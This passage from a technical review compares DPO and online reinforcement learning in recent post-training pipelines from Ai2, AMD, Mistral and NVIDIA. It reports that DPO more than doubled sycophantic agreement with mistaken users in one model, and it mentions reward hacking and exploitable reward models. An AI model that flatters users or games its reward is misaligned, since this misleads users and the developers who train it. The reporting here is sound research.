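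For the reasoning version, more fine-tuning on the strong model's responses lowered the average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on strong-weak pairs raised it to 72.9. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, by contrast, imitating the best responses brought most of the benefit. The results probably differ because that study began with a weak model that had much to learn by imitation, whereas Ai2 thinks its model had already learned from better examples than the strong model's responses.

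Labelling by authorship makes DPO reward anything the strong model does more often than the weak one, good or bad. This is because the reward that best fits such pairs is $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{strong}}/\pi_{\mathrm{weak}})$, by the same algebra as for Mutual-Taught. If the strong model's odds of agreeing with a mistaken user are 1.2 times the weak model's, exact optimisation at $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the trained policy's odds of agreeing by about six.

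*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7B Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on only the GPT-judged pairs led to less sycophantic agreement than training on only the strong-weak pairs, as one would expect if authorship labels were part of the cause.

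Ai2 also found that more preference data could make a model worse. Scores on AlpacaEval and on logic puzzles stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, and further training lowered some of them. Scores on competition mathematics had not peaked by then. Ai2 therefore tunes the size of the dataset along with the learning rate, which amounts to early stopping. It also limits the difference in length between the two responses in a chat pair to 100 tokens, because preferred responses tend to be longer.

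A drop in accuracy after DPO doesn't always mean over-optimisation. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a single DPO stage on Olmo 3's ready-made reasoning pairs. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. DPO initially left it less accurate than the fine-tuned model it started from, although the same recipe caused no drop in an ordinary network. The mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the subnetworks had settings suited to much higher learning rates. After the developers switched these mechanisms off, DPO improved response quality without harming reasoning.

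### Online training after DPO or in its place

Ai2 follows DPO with reinforcement learning on the policy's own responses. Programs check mathematics, code and formatting instructions, and a language model grades chat. In single runs of the 7B reasoning model, the fine-tuned version averaged 70.1 before either step. DPO alone raised this to 72.7, reinforcement learning alone to 71.9, and both together to 74.1. DPO on other models' responses can therefore be a useful first step before training on fresh samples.

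The new rewards can also cause over-optimisation. When Ai2 rewarded only instruction-following, the model's AlpacaEval score fell as its instruction-following score rose. Mixing several kinds of tasks prevented this trade-off, but the 32B chat model's AlpacaEval score still fell from 69.7 after DPO to 59.8 after reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 23.3% to 57.9% over the same stage.

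In *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral puts preference training last. The reasoning models go through reinforcement learning and then online DPO, which is added because they are weak at conversation. The chat models go straight from fine-tuning to online DPO. For each prompt, the current policy generates two responses, and a reward model estimates the probability that each is better. The loss uses these probabilities instead of hard labels, so the margin has a finite target, as it does in CREAM.

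Mistral found online DPO significantly better than DPO on fixed pairs, but gives no figures for the comparison. It considers fresh samples especially useful against responses that never end. A fixed dataset is unlikely to contain such responses, but they appear when the policy generates its own, and a simple rule then marks any endless loop as the loser, without relying on the reward model's judgement. Mistral does not mention retraining the reward model. It notes that Qwen 3 has separate reinforcement learning stages for reasoning and for general tasks.

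NVIDIA is the clearest case of a developer that moved from DPO to online reinforcement learning. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training on tasks with checkable answers, then on preferences, then on checkable tasks again. DPO appears in an appendix, where it is used to reduce hallucinated tool calls. The post-training chapter gives no reason for the move. NVIDIA does say that it uses a reward model that reasons in words before scoring because such models generalise better and are harder to exploit. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) adds that training on all tasks at once is more stable and less prone to reward hacking than the company's earlier approach of one stage per task.

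In the preference stage, the policy generated 16 responses per prompt, and the reward model compared each with the next one in a circle, which took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed for every pair. Because the reward model scored only final answers, nothing discouraged long reasoning, and the reasoning quickly grew longer. NVIDIA corrected this with a bonus for responses shorter than others to the same prompt, which cut response length by 30% without loss of accuracy.

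*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same preference data and the same kind of reward model but compares all pairs, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also has a separate preference stage late in training. In these pipelines the responses are always fresh, but the reward model is trained on existing preference collections, and NVIDIA does not describe retraining it on the policy's responses. Instead, NVIDIA used a large reward model as the labeller. The one for Nemotron 3 Nano has 235 billion parameters, about eight times as many as the policy. An older test by Bai and colleagues gives some support for this choice. They trained reward models on separate halves of their data, optimised policies against one half's model and scored them with the other's. The two scores eventually diverged, but larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.
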